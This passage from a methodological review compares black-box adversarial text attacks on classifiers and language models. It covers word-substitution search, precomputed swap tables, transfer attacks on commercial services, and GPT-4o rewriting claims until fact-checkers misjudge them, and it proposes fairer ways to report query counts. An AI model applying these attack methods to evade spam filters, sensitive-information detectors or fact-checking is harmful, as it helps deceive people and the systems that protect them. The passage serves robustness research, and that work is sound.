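Hossam and colleagues also report queries per changed word, which fell from 52.5 to 39.7 in this test. Part of that fall came from changing more words, which does not make the attack better. The results are for whichever related dataset worked best, which an attacker could identify only by trying several on the victim model.

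In a follow-up, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, trained the ranking model to imitate the victim model. They replaced the labels in the training data with the victim model's own probabilities, which takes preparation queries. One version sent the victim model reviews from the related dataset. The other sent 5,000 reviews from the test set of the dataset under attack. The average number of test-time queries was:

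| Victim model and texts | Original method | Using related reviews | Using 5,000 test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, long film reviews | 402.5 | 345.6 | 382.6 |
| Convolutional network, Amazon film reviews | 351.7 | 337.8 | 352.2 |
| Recurrent network, long film reviews | 440.2 | 652.7 | 444.4 |
| Recurrent network, Amazon film reviews | 368.7 | 336.0 | 357.2 |

The victim models' accuracy under attack changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in every case. Imitating the victim model on related reviews saved queries in three cases and increased them by 48% in the fourth. Using the test reviews made little difference. This may be because the printed training formula compares the ranking model's output for one review with the victim model's output for a different one. If the reviews were paired at random, the ranking model could learn little more than the victim model's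 average output. Even in the best case for this version, the attacker saved 20 queries per review, so it took about 250 reviews to make up for the 5,000 preparation queries.

### Reusing the replies from earlier attacks

An attacker who alters many texts to fool the same victim model collects thousands of its replies. BufferSearch uses these replies to discard weak synonyms. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) also uses them to rank words. It puts the price of a 1,000-query attack on a cloud service at $0.50 to $1.

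The attack ranks the words of the first text by deletion. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to all the texts it has sent so far, to predict from a text's words whether it fooled the victim model. The attack ranks the next text's words by their coefficients in this regression, which requires only labels. This ranking is rough because the coefficients reflect which words are present when an attack succeeds, and a word that successful attacks usually replace, such as "warm", is missing from those texts.

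The attack chooses synonyms using the victim model's replies about the current text. It takes the replacement that has lowered the model's confidence most and subtracts the original word's vector from the replacement's. If replacing "warm" with "cordial" has worked best so far, the attack looks for synonyms of "honest" that differ from "honest" roughly as "cordial" differs from "warm". The version based on TextFooler tests about 30 of the 100 nearest words. It still needs scores to measure how much each replacement lowers the model's confidence.

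Li and Yang claim that the method cuts the average number of queries by a factor of 3 to 30. Their results for BERT give a different range for each type of search:

| Search and texts | Queries before | Queries after | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, long film reviews | 1,134 | 404 | 2.8 |
| TextFooler, Yelp reviews | 827 | 471 | 1.8 |
| TextFooler, news summaries | 357 | 188 | 1.9 |
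| Genetic algorithm, long film reviews | 6,493 | 212 | 31 |
| Genetic algorithm, Yelp reviews | 6,137 | 187 | 33 |
| Genetic algorithm, news summaries | 3,495 | 177 | 20 |

The large reductions in queries were all measured on the genetic algorithm, where the comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing replies. Li and Yang took the "before" figures from another paper. Their version kept a population of about five texts, while Alzantot and colleagues used 60, and a smaller population needs fewer queries per generation.

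The TextFooler results are better evidence. The new method lowered BERT's accuracy under attack slightly further on all three datasets, and the averages appear to include the queries that the attack learned from, since it starts with an empty record. On long film reviews, the new ranking alone cut the average from 1,134 to 430 queries. That saving of about 700 queries is far more than the 215 or so that deletion takes, so the attack must also have tested fewer synonyms. Explain2Attack had the opposite effect, perhaps because its ranking model learned nothing from the victim model. However, the new ranking raised the share of words replaced from 6.1% to 8.7%.

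### A table of swaps that tend to work

Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, prepare a score for every swap in advance. They run PWWS on about 10,000 training texts and record which synonyms it uses. For a word w and a synonym w′, they define the adversarial boosting preference as

A(w, w′) = P(w, w′) × I(w, w′).

P is the share of w's occurrences that PWWS replaced with w′. I is the average fall in the original label's probability when w′ replaces w and nothing else changes. The attacker calculates these values separately for each label, because a swap that makes positive reviews look negative may not make negative reviews look positive.

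Suppose "warm" occurs 200 times in the positive training reviews. PWWS replaced it with "cordial" 60 times, for an average fall of 0.20, and with "friendly" 20 times, for an average fall of 0.25. Then "cordial" scores 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 and "friendly" scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Each score is the total fall from that swap divided by the number of times "warm" occurs, so it depends on how often PWWS made the swap as well as on the average fall.

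The attacker can use these scores in two ways. The query-free form ranks words by the score of their best available swap, then swaps the top quarter of the words, which is five in the twenty-word review.

The guided form makes the swaps one at a time, in the same order, and queries the victim model after each. For example, if the table's first four swaps replaced "warm" with "cordial", "honest" with "frank", "performances" with a synonym and "carry" with "bear", the label could flip after the fourth swap, using four queries. If the label hasn't changed after every swap has been made, the attack tries up to 100 rounds of random swaps, favouring those with high scores. Once the label is wrong, it tries to restore original words in 20 rounds.

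At test time, the guided form only has to know whether the label has changed. PWWS needs scores, so the attacker needs score access during preparation but can manage with label-only access afterwards. For BERT, the success rates and average numbers of queries were:

| Texts | PWWS | Particle swarm | Guided form | Query-free form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 100%, 4,681 | 98.6%, 10,120 | 99.9%, 28 | 98.7%, 0 |
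| Short phrases from film reviews | 88.7%, 362 | 99.7%, 1,627 | 85.4%, 28 | 63.0%, 0 |
| Short film reviews | 88.9%, 398 | 99.4%, 1,726 | 89.3%, 25 | 68.3%, 0 |

Yu and colleagues claim that the guided form uses 10 to 500 times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks. Their results for three victim models support this, with factors ranging from 13 against PWWS on short phrases to 507 against particle swarms on long film reviews. But both of those attacks use many queries, and the gap with TextFooler is smaller. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on short film reviews, about seven times as many as the guided form, although the candidate sets were different.

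Most of the guided form's successes take very few queries. On short film reviews, making the swaps in order fooled BERT 85.2% of the time with an average of three queries. Adding the random swaps raised the success rate to 89.3% and the average to 14 queries. Restoring words took 11 more queries and reduced the share of words changed from 16.0% to 11.9%.

The query-free form's success on long film reviews is less impressive because it involves changing a quarter of the words, or about 63 in a 253-word review, whereas the guided form changed 3%. On short film reviews, ten volunteers judged 70.8% of the query-free texts natural, compared with 86.5% of the originals.

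### When preparation pays for itself

The averages for the guided form leave out preparation. If preparation takes Q queries, the attacker attacks m texts, and each attack takes q queries, the true average per text is

Q/m + q.

For BERT and short film reviews, Yu and colleagues ran PWWS on 9,662 texts. If these took as many queries as the test texts did, or 398 each, preparation took about 3.85 million queries. The guided form then needs 25 queries per text:

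| Texts attacked | Average per text, guided form with preparation | Average per text, PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,870 | 398 |
| 10,000 | 410 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 398 |

The two methods use the same average number of queries per text when 3.85 million/m + 25 = 398, or at about 10,300 texts. This is slightly more than the number of preparation texts because the preparation consists of PWWS attacks. Using 1,000 preparation texts would lower the break-even point to about 1,070 texts, but the attack would also succeed less often.

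An attacker who prepares on their own model sends the victim model no queries during preparation, but the attack succeeds less often. When Yu and colleagues built the table with BERT, the query-free form fooled another model, ALBERT, on 57.5% of short film reviews, compared with 78.6% when they built it with ALBERT itself. They also attacked Amazon's sentiment service using a combined table from three of their own models and three datasets, and the guided form fooled the service on 96% of 50 reviews.

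An attacker can also prepare once for many inputs by finding a universal suffix, text that causes errors when added to many different inputs. *FlipJev* (2026) describes an attack that uses its whole query budget to search for such a suffix on Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities. Another attack finds its suffix on a local surrogate without querying Jev, but according to *FlipJev*, that suffix changes the meaning of the input by adding a new request from the user.

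### Altered texts that fool more than one model

For a transfer attack, the attacker can train the surrogate on public labelled data. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) describes training it on the victim model's own answers instead.

Texts altered to fool one model often fail to fool another. In tests by Yu and colleagues, PWWS fooled BERT on 88.9% of short film reviews, but the same altered reviews fooled ALBERT only 40.6% of the time. Reviews altered to fool a recurrent network fooled BERT 22.8% of the time. One likely reason is that PWWS stops altering a text as soon as the surrogate's label changes. The surrogate then only barely misclassifies the text, and a slightly different model may still classify it correctly.

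*SEP-Attack* keeps going after the label flips. Its surrogates for attacking BERT are ALBERT, RoBERTa (another relative of BERT), a recurrent network and a convolutional network. It judges each altered text X by

δ(X) = Σ w_n [M_n(X, y) − max M_n(X, y′)],

where M_n(X, y) is the probability that surrogate n gives the correct label y, the maximum is over all the wrong labels y′, and w_n is the surrogate's weight. A low δ means that the surrogates favour a wrong label by a wide margin. The attacker doesn't know which surrogate most resembles the victim model, so the attack repeats the search with several different sets of weights.

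Each search alternates between replacing words until about 20% of the text has changed and undoing the least useful replacements until the share falls to about 15%. From all the resulting texts, the attack picks ten whose close variants also have a low δ, since these should depend less on the details of any one model. The attacker then tries them on the victim model.

With BERT as the victim model, the paper compares these ten attempts with six query-based attacks that each had 100 queries:

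| Texts | Best query-based attack, 100 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| News summaries | 40.5% | 58.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.9% | 93.0% |
| Long film reviews | 45.4% | 99.1% |

The advantage on long texts is partly due to the test's limits on queries and word changes. TextFooler can't finish ranking the words of a 215-word review with 100 queries, while the transfer attack can change 32 of them under the 15% limit. The results on commercial services are more informative, because the attacker knew less about those models. On 100 Yelp reviews, the transfer attack fooled Google's service 75.3% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the best query-based attack, and Alibaba's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.8%. It also fooled Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews and 32% to 42% of news summaries.

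Choosing the weights and final texts carefully added little. On news summaries, random weights reduced the success rate against BERT from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the final selection reduced it to 58.4%. A simpler attack that ran TextFooler on a group of surrogates succeeded only 12.7% of the time, so most of the improvement probably comes from the longer search.

### One text and one attempt

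*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) assumes that the attacker can submit only one text and never sees a reply. The attack keeps the first half of the original text and writes a new second half with GPT-2, a small language model. The surrogate is the same GPT-2 with a classification layer on top, and only this layer, which has about 1,000 adjustable numbers, needs training.

The attacker trains it on a different dataset for the victim model's task. To attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, for example, they use another collection. The attack then writes the new half one token at a time:

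1. GPT-2 reads the text so far and computes probabilities for the next token.
2. The classification layer measures how strongly these probabilities point to the correct label.
3. The attack uses gradients to adjust GPT-2's internal state in the direction that increases the classification error. It repeats this ten times.
4. GPT-2 computes a new set of probabilities from the adjusted state.
5. The attack combines the two sets and draws the next token.

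If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ is the adjusted one, the combined probability is proportional to

p^(1−λ) × p̃^λ.

Na and colleagues set λ to 0.97, so the adjusted probabilities dominate.

The attack fooled two BERT detectors of sensitive information on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts, but two BERT spam filters on only 5.1% and 0.7%. The sensitive texts average 22 and 29 words, while the spam messages average more than 300, so the unchanged half of a spam message may contain enough evidence for the filter to classify it correctly.

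Most of the rival attacks had ten queries per text and succeeded close to 0% of the time. Ten queries are too few to rank the words of most texts, so this is weak evidence of the attacks' quality. In a fairer test, the rivals queried a BERT surrogate until they fooled it, and the resulting texts were then sent to a convolutional network trained on different data. Q-FAKER fooled this network on 64.6% of texts from one sensitive-information dataset, compared with 33.8% for BERT-Attack. On a dataset of toxic posts, both attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time.

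For the attack to transfer, the attacker must know the victim model's task, which Na and colleagues list as a limitation, and have another dataset in which the same kinds of wording go with the same labels.

Replacing half a text can also change its meaning. One original sentence says that two people belonged to "enrons office of the chairman", but the altered version says only that they were part of "the same enrons group". If the reference to the chairman's office made the sentence sensitive, the detector's new answer is correct. However, in samples of 50 pairs from two datasets, human evaluators labeled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals. Their accuracy fell from 84% to 82% on one dataset and from 97% to 94% on the other, and they rated the preservation of meaning at about 3.8 out of 5.

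It is also unclear how much the surrogate contributes. In a test on toxic comments, raising λ increased success only slightly, so many of the successes may come simply from writing a new second half.

### Ten attempts by a language model

A capable language model can rewrite a whole sentence without a list of synonyms or training on the victim's task. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to attack fact-checking systems, which take a claim, retrieve evidence and judge whether the claim is true. The attacker knows the right answer, sees only the system's yes-or-no verdict and can make up to ten queries per claim. After each failure, a second instance of GPT-4o revises the instructions for the next rewrite.

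They tested the attack on 500 political claims, with three modern systems and an older one called ClaimBuster. The success rates were:

| System | Full attack | Rewriting with fixed instructions | Best word- or character-level attack, using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.34% | 35.92% | 2.18% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 20.11% | 3.90% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 14.55% | 1.16% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 95.02% | 26.56% |

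The percentages match a denominator of the claims that each system initially judged correctly, which number 356 to 431 for the modern systems. The paper's margins of error assume 500 claims, so they are slightly too small. They should be about 4 to 5 percentage points, which still leaves a large gap between rewriting and the other attacks.

But the comparison is unequal, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge. TextFooler and the three other rivals need scores, which the fact-checkers don't return, so they searched on a surrogate, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar claims, without feedback from the real systems. The surrogate also classifies a claim by its wording alone, without looking up evidence. Each rival had only ten queries to the surrogate.

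The version with fixed instructions can still submit up to ten rewrites and stop when one works, so it doesn't fully separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access to the real system, although Bethany and colleagues argue that it does. A single rewrite, chosen without any replies from the system, would be a fairer match for the surrogate attacks. The experiment also left out label-only word substitution, which could have queried the fact-checkers directly, though ten queries would rarely be enough for it.

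ClaimBuster often returned a result of "not enough information", which the experiment counted as an error. A successful attack therefore often means that the system found no matching claim, which is less serious than declaring a false claim true.

Every rewrite had to pass two automatic similarity tests and a check by GPT-4o that the central assertion was unchanged. Three people helped set the thresholds using 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites. Small changes matter more in these claims than in film reviews because they can make a false claim true. If any of the successful rewrites did this, the real success rates are lower.

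The attack needs few queries to the victim because most of its computation runs on GPT-4o. Attacking one claim costs $0.30 to $0.50 in language model fees and takes 45 to 90 seconds. Of the attacks that succeed, 60% to 75% do so within the first four attempts.

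## Comparing attacks by number of queries

Guo and colleagues tested two score-based and five label-only attacks on the same BERT classifier with the same query budgets. With 50 queries per short film review, the label-only attacks fooled BERT on 90.66% of the reviews, while TextFooler, a score-based attack, fooled it on 13.69%.

Much of the gap in success rate between TextFooler and the label-only attacks at 50 queries arises because TextFooler ranks a review's words before it tries any synonyms. Ranking the words of a 20-word review takes up to 21 queries. That leaves about 29 for testing synonyms, and the first word alone may have 50 of them. Access to scores can't have hurt TextFooler, since an attacker can ignore them. The five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share a random start, which usually finds a wrong label in a few queries. They differ in how many words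 remain changed. After 50 queries, LBA had changed 14.03% of the words and HLBB, the genetic attack, had changed 30.95%. TextFooler changed 11.39% in the few reviews where it succeeded.

| Texts and budget | Success, TextFooler | Success, label-only | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, HLBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% |
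| Short film reviews, 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 24.1% |
| Yelp reviews, 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| Yelp reviews, 600 | 80.1% | 99.6% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 20.2% |
| Long film reviews, 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Long film reviews, 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 18.8% |

The gap on short film reviews shrinks from 77 percentage points with 50 queries to 42 with 100 and 21 with 150. On long film reviews, it shrinks from 47 points at the smallest budget to 18 at the largest. Against a convolutional network, TextFooler was only 2 points behind on short film reviews with 150 queries (96.1% to 98.1%) and slightly ahead on news summaries with 300. The smallest budgets put TextFooler at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues set them below the number of queries it normally needs, which is 110 for a short film review.

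Changing more words explains HLBB's advantage better than it explains LBA's. With 100 queries per short film review, LBA changed fewer words than TextFooler (12.4% compared with 13.9%) and still succeeded far more often. On long film reviews, LBA would keep its lead at the smallest query budget even if attacks that changed 10% or more of the words were counted as failures. It changed an average of 4.21% of the words there, so at most 42% of its successes can have changed 10% or more. Without those, it would still have fooled BERT on at least 50% of the reviews, compared with at most 40.3% for TextFooler.

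The two kinds of attack also follow different rules. TextFooler accepts a synonym only if the whole text stays similar enough to the original, while the random start checks only the part of speech. Yoo and colleagues require search methods to be compared on a common set of candidates, but Guo and colleagues don't describe one. TextFooler is also old and was not designed for small numbers of queries. The result therefore shows that TextFooler is a poor choice for 50 queries, but it doesn't show that scores are of little use.

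Many of the label-only successes are doubtful as well. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each attack. For short film reviews altered with 100 queries, they chose the original label 70.4% of the time for LBA and 62.8% for HLBB. On long film reviews, the figures were 90.6% for LBA and 64.4% for HLBB. If 70.4% of LBA's successes on short reviews were genuine, its success rate there would fall from 93.57% to about 66%. This correction is rough because Guo and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of the unaltered reviews. They also didn't show the volunteers any of TextFooler's texts.

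Scores look valuable again when the number of changed words is limited. Zhu and colleagues compared their label-only attack, LimeAttack, with TextFooler, which uses scores, on short film reviews. They set no query budget but kept their 10% limit on changed words, which usually allowed only one replacement because the reviews average 18 words. Against BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 46.5% of reviews with an average of 51 queries, while LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% but used an average of 821.

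### One attack with three success rates

All three papers tested LeapAttack, a label-only attack, on BERT with short film reviews and 100 queries. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 93.57%, *PivotAttack* reports 37.6%, and Zhu and colleagues report 26.5%.

| | Guo and colleagues | *PivotAttack* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.6% | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Words changed | 17.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
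| Limit on changed words | None stated | Probably 10% | Below 10% |
| BERT's accuracy before the attack | About 96% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Reviews sampled | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs averaged | Not stated | 3 | 5 |

The limit on changed words is probably the main cause. *PivotAttack* states a limit outright only for a separate test on question answering, where it is 20%. But its appendix mentions a budget for changes that very short sentences don't fit within, so for one dataset the researchers used only sentences of more than 10 tokens. A limit of "less than 10%" would require exactly this restriction, because changing one word in ten already reaches 10%.

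Such a limit could account for the whole difference between 93.6% and 37.6%. Suppose that 40% of LeapAttack's successes in the experiment by Guo and colleagues changed about 5% of the words, as in *PivotAttack*, and would have passed the limit. The other successes would then have to change about 25% of the words, or five in a 20-word review, to produce the overall average of 17%. That is plausible for an attack that starts with random replacements, but it doesn't prove that the limit was the only cause.

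The victim models differed too. Guo and colleagues used the BERT classifier from the TextAttack library and don't state its accuracy, but it can be calculated from their success rates. All nine rates for short film reviews are fractions of 482, such as 437/482 (90.66%) and 66/482 (13.69%), so BERT must have classified 482 of the 500 reviews correctly. That is an accuracy of 96.4%, about 11 points higher than in the other two papers. The same calculation for long film reviews gives 268 correctly classified texts, which would be only 54% of 500, so this test probably used fewer than 500 reviews.

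Candidate sets are harder to compare. *PivotAttack* uses the 50 nearest words in the corrected embeddings, as do Zhu and colleagues. Guo and colleagues remove synonyms with a different part of speech but don't state how many synonyms they start with. A smaller or more strictly filtered set would normally lower the success rate, so this difference may partly offset the others.

Even the two lower figures, 37.6% and 26.5%, are 11 points apart, although the budget, the number of candidates and BERT's accuracy nearly match. The other four attacks that both papers tested show gaps of 10 to 12 points. The papers' results are much closer for the same reviews with a convolutional network, and for Yahoo questions with BERT. The cause is therefore more likely to be something about this particular model or sample than the attacks' software. Confirming the cause would require running one version of LeapAttack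 on the same reviews and the same copy of BERT, with and without the 10% limit.

The limit also affects the ranking in *PivotAttack*. Against BERT on short film reviews, PivotAttack succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for HyGloadAttack, a label-only attack from 2024, and 40.1% for LimeAttack. But PivotAttack uses a flexible limit for itself, which starts at 10% and adds the number of remaining queries divided by the number of words in the text, up to a maximum that the paper doesn't give. With ten queries left for an 18-word review, the formula adds 56 percentage points, so the unstated maximum is the only meaningful limit.

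With the limit fixed at 10%, PivotAttack fooled a recurrent network on 47.2% of short film reviews and 14.4% of Yelp reviews. LimeAttack did slightly better on the short film reviews, at 48.3%, and TextHacker did slightly better on Yelp, at 14.5%. If the other attacks had to stay under a fixed 10% limit, PivotAttack's lead on this model came from its looser rule.

Small differences between attacks may also be due to chance. When an attack succeeds on 40% of 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues ran each attack five times. LimeAttack led TextHoaxer by 29.2% to 27.0% on BERT, with a p-value of 0.067. *PivotAttack* reports averages over three runs but no measure of spread.

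### Language models as victims

Guo and colleagues also attacked two open chat models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, each with 7 billion parameters. With 50 queries per short film review, the random start fooled Llama 2 on about 90% of reviews and Vicuna on 97%, so neither was clearly harder to fool than BERT. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the rates were 63% and 75%, well below BERT's 97%. LBA changed 13% of the words in these longer reviews for Llama 2 and 10% for Vicuna.

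The paper lists a third model as GPT-4o, with attack success rates of 72% on short film reviews and 51% on Yelp. But it gives the model's full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, which is a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model classified the reviews. LBA had to change about a fifth of the words to fool the model, and may have changed the review's meaning in many of its successful attacks.

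Zhu and colleagues tested LimeAttack on two older OpenAI models using 100 short film reviews, with 100 queries per review and the 10% limit on changed words. Its success rate was 61% against text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, and 25% against gpt-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model behind ChatGPT. Before the attack, the models' accuracy was 82% and 92%, respectively. With 100 reviews, each success rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, much smaller than the 36-point gap between them.

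*PivotAttack* includes a more useful comparison, because it tests the same language model with and without extra training. The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in 2024. In the zero-shot version, a prompt asks the model to classify each text, with no training on the task. In the fine-tuned version, the researchers first train a small set of added weights on labelled examples. These are PivotAttack's results with 100 queries:

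| Texts | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Success, zero-shot | Success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 89.0% | 98.3% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 88.5% | 97.1% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Short film reviews | 79.7% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Film-review sentences | 85.3% | 95.8% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Yahoo questions by topic | 23.7% | 64.0% | 93.5% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning appears to make the model much harder to fool, but this depends on how the researchers calculated success. Before any attack, the zero-shot model sorted only 23.7% of the Yahoo questions into the correct one of ten topics. *PivotAttack* defines the success rate as the share of examples that the attack causes the model to misclassify, but doesn't say whether this excludes the model's original mistakes. Read literally, Zhu and colleagues' formula divides the number of texts that end up with a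 wrong label by the total number of texts.

If *PivotAttack* used that formula, 76.3 points of the 93.5% would be errors the model made without the attack, and the attack would have fooled it on 73% of the questions it first got right. For short film reviews, the corrected rate would be 30% for both versions of the model, so the benefit of fine-tuning would disappear there, though it would remain on the other four datasets. In the paper's main classification tests, every success rate is higher than the model's original error rate. This must be true if the paper used that formula, but it could easily be true under the usual definition too.

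The same doubt applies to the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google released in 2025. PivotAttack's success rate against it was 62.2% on short film reviews and 54.6% on film-review sentences. Before the attack, the model classified 61% of those sentences correctly, not much better than guessing between two labels.

The wording of the prompt also affected success rates. On film-review sentences, asking zero-shot Qwen2.5 to reason step by step reduced PivotAttack's success rate from 53.2% to 46.8%, and giving the model a persona reduced it to 45.1%. For the fine-tuned version, the rates with the same prompts were 30.3%, 25.7% and 24.2%. The attacks' ranking also varied with the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning halved the success rate of one rival, VIWHard, but lowered LimeAttack's by only about five points.

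All the language models named in these papers are either small or from before mid-2025. The results show that a cheap language model used as a classifier can be about as easy to fool as BERT, but they provide little evidence about the large models of late 2026.

### What goes into a query count

Researchers can count the queries of one attack in several ways, and the choice can change which attack looks cheapest. In its question-answering test, *PivotAttack* gives these figures for attacks on BERT with at most 300 queries:

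| Attack | Success | Average queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 48.3% | 165 | 342 |
| LimeAttack | 43.2% | 126 | 292 |
| VIWHard | 21.6% | 119 | 551 |

The paper doesn't state whether its average number of queries covers all inputs or only successful attacks. The last column divides this average by the success rate, which gives the number of queries per success if the average covers all inputs. In that case, VIWHard makes the fewest queries on average but the most per successful attack. If the average covers only successful attacks, the last column is wrong and the table leaves out the queries made in failed attacks. An average over successes also tends to make an attack that fails often look more efficient, because it keeps only the inputs that were easy to attack.

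A query limit also lowers the average number of queries, because it cuts off the attempts that would use the most. When Zhu and colleagues removed a limit of 1,000 queries, LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on short film reviews rose from 39.3% to 47.6%, and its average rose from 153 queries to 821. If both averages cover only successes, each additional success took about 4,000 queries.

The average number of queries also depends on when an attack stops. TextFooler stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label. LBA gets a wrong label early but continues until it has used its whole query budget, so its average equals the budget. Counting only the queries before the first wrong label would make LBA seem to need very few, but the text at that point is clumsy because it comes from random replacements. For such an attack, the useful figures are the success rate and the share of words changed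 at a given number of queries.

An attack's query count should include its starting phase. Guo and colleagues include the queries of the random start in every budget. An experiment that began counting at the first misclassified text would omit the phase that determines whether the attack succeeds. The count should also include queries used to rank words and queries made in advance to train a surrogate or fill a table of swaps.

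A fixed query budget allows fewer queries per word on longer texts. Guo and colleagues allow at least 50 queries for a 20-word review and 400 for a 215-word review, or roughly two per word. *PivotAttack* allows 100 for every text, which is more than five per word for short film reviews but less than one for Yahoo questions and Yelp reviews. An attack that needs one query per word can't finish ranking the words in those longer texts. The smaller budget per word helps explain why PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews. The BERT classifier in *PivotAttack* also ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, so an attacker who doesn't know this can waste queries on words that have no effect.

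Some attacks, such as the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, send the same text more than once unless the program stores the replies. Whether reusing a stored reply counts as a query is a matter of convention, but an attacker who is charged per query pays only for the texts sent.

Storing replies works only if the victim model always gives the same answer to the same query. Guo and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers nearly but not completely predictable. A text close to the point where the label changes could get a wrong label once and the correct one the next time. Repeating the query would then be worthwhile, and an attack that counts the first wrong label as a success could have succeeded by chance.

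### Time on the attacker's own machine

Query counts don't include the attacker's local computation, such as LBA's checks on similarity, grammar and fluency. Guo and colleagues don't report how long these checks take. An attack can reduce its queries by doing more computation locally, and a table of query counts then shows the reduction but not the extra computation.

Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons should take local running time into account. Most of their evidence comes from transfer attacks on image classifiers, which refine an image on surrogate models before sending it to the victim model. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of refinement steps. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. One attack was slightly worse than another after 100 steps but better when both had the same amount of time, because it could take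 nearly twice as many steps. Its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% with enough running time.

For attacks that query the victim model, they recommend reporting running time alongside the number of queries. This is sensible for text attacks too, although running time is harder to compare between papers because it depends on the hardware, as they acknowledge. Running time also matters less when queries are scarce. An attacker with 100 queries and several hours available would accept an hour of computing to save ten queries.

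Zhu and colleagues tried ranking words with SHAP, which takes more computing than the simple linear model in LimeAttack. With 100 queries, the success rates against a convolutional network were almost the same, at 49.7% with SHAP and 49.9% with the linear model. With 2,000 queries, SHAP reached 61.2% and the linear model 59.4%. They kept the linear model because it was faster, which makes sense for small query budgets.

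A comparison can also be unfair when only one attack uses local resources. In an experiment that Suya and colleagues repeated, a new attack on image classifiers had access to four surrogate models and averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack had no surrogates and averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues then combined Square Attack with the same four surrogates. They first sent the victim images that fooled the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed to fool the victim. The average fell to 117 queries, and every attack succeeded. The new attack's published advantage had come from the surrogates, which it used less effectively than this simple combination did.

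A similar test for text would initialize TextFooler from the same random starting point as a competing label-only attack, or use TextFooler's remaining queries to restore original words after the label flips.

### Seven attacks under the same budget

Guo and colleagues' results allow the widest comparison of score-based and label-only attacks on one model. The table shows each attack's success rate against BERT and the share of words it changed, using the middle query budget for each kind of review.

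| Attack | Access | Short film reviews, 100 queries | Long film reviews, 700 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Scores | 58.9%, 12.1% | 69.8%, 6.5% |
| TextFooler | Scores | 51.9%, 13.9% | 66.0%, 4.5% |
| HLBB | Labels | 93.6%, 27.2% | 88.8%, 19.9% |
| TextHoaxer | Labels | 93.6%, 16.9% | 88.8%, 10.0% |
| LeapAttack | Labels | 93.6%, 17.0% | 88.8%, 10.9% |
| HQA-Attack | Labels | 93.6%, 16.2% | 88.8%, 14.0% |
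| LBA | Labels | 93.6%, 12.4% | 88.8%, 3.9% |

The five label-only rows are directly comparable because those attacks share a starting method, and LBA is clearly the best of them. Comparisons with the two score-based attacks are less exact, because those attacks stop at the first wrong label and filter candidates differently, and their figures for changed words are averages over fewer and probably easier reviews. TextBugger is also the only one of these attacks that misspells words.

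This comparison leaves out LimeAttack and PivotAttack because their published results come from experiments that limit how many words can be changed. Nobody has published a test of LBA under that limit, so it is unknown whether LBA or PivotAttack is better when an attacker may change only one or two words. The comparison also leaves out Bayesian search and BufferSearch, score-based attacks that need far fewer queries than TextFooler. Including either could change the impression that label-only attacks do better when few queries are allowed.

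### What a fair comparison would report

Most of the disagreements above come from details that a paper could state in a few lines. Researchers who compare attacks by queries should report:

- The exact victim model, its accuracy on the sampled texts and how many of them it classified correctly. The success rate should cover only those texts. For a language model, the report also needs the prompt, the temperature and the treatment of refusals.
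- What each reply contains, and any surrogate models, training data or earlier replies that the attacker has. Rival attacks should get the same resources.
- The source of the candidates, the filters and the limit on changed words, which should be the same for every attack. If an attack needs its own rules, a second test should run it under the shared ones.
- Success and words changed at several budgets, from a few dozen queries up to the point where more queries stop helping. The count should start with the first text sent to the victim model.
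- Average queries over all inputs as well as over successes, with preparation queries and local running time listed separately.
- The share of altered texts to which people still give the original label, next to the same figure for the unaltered texts.
- The spread of the results over repeated runs.

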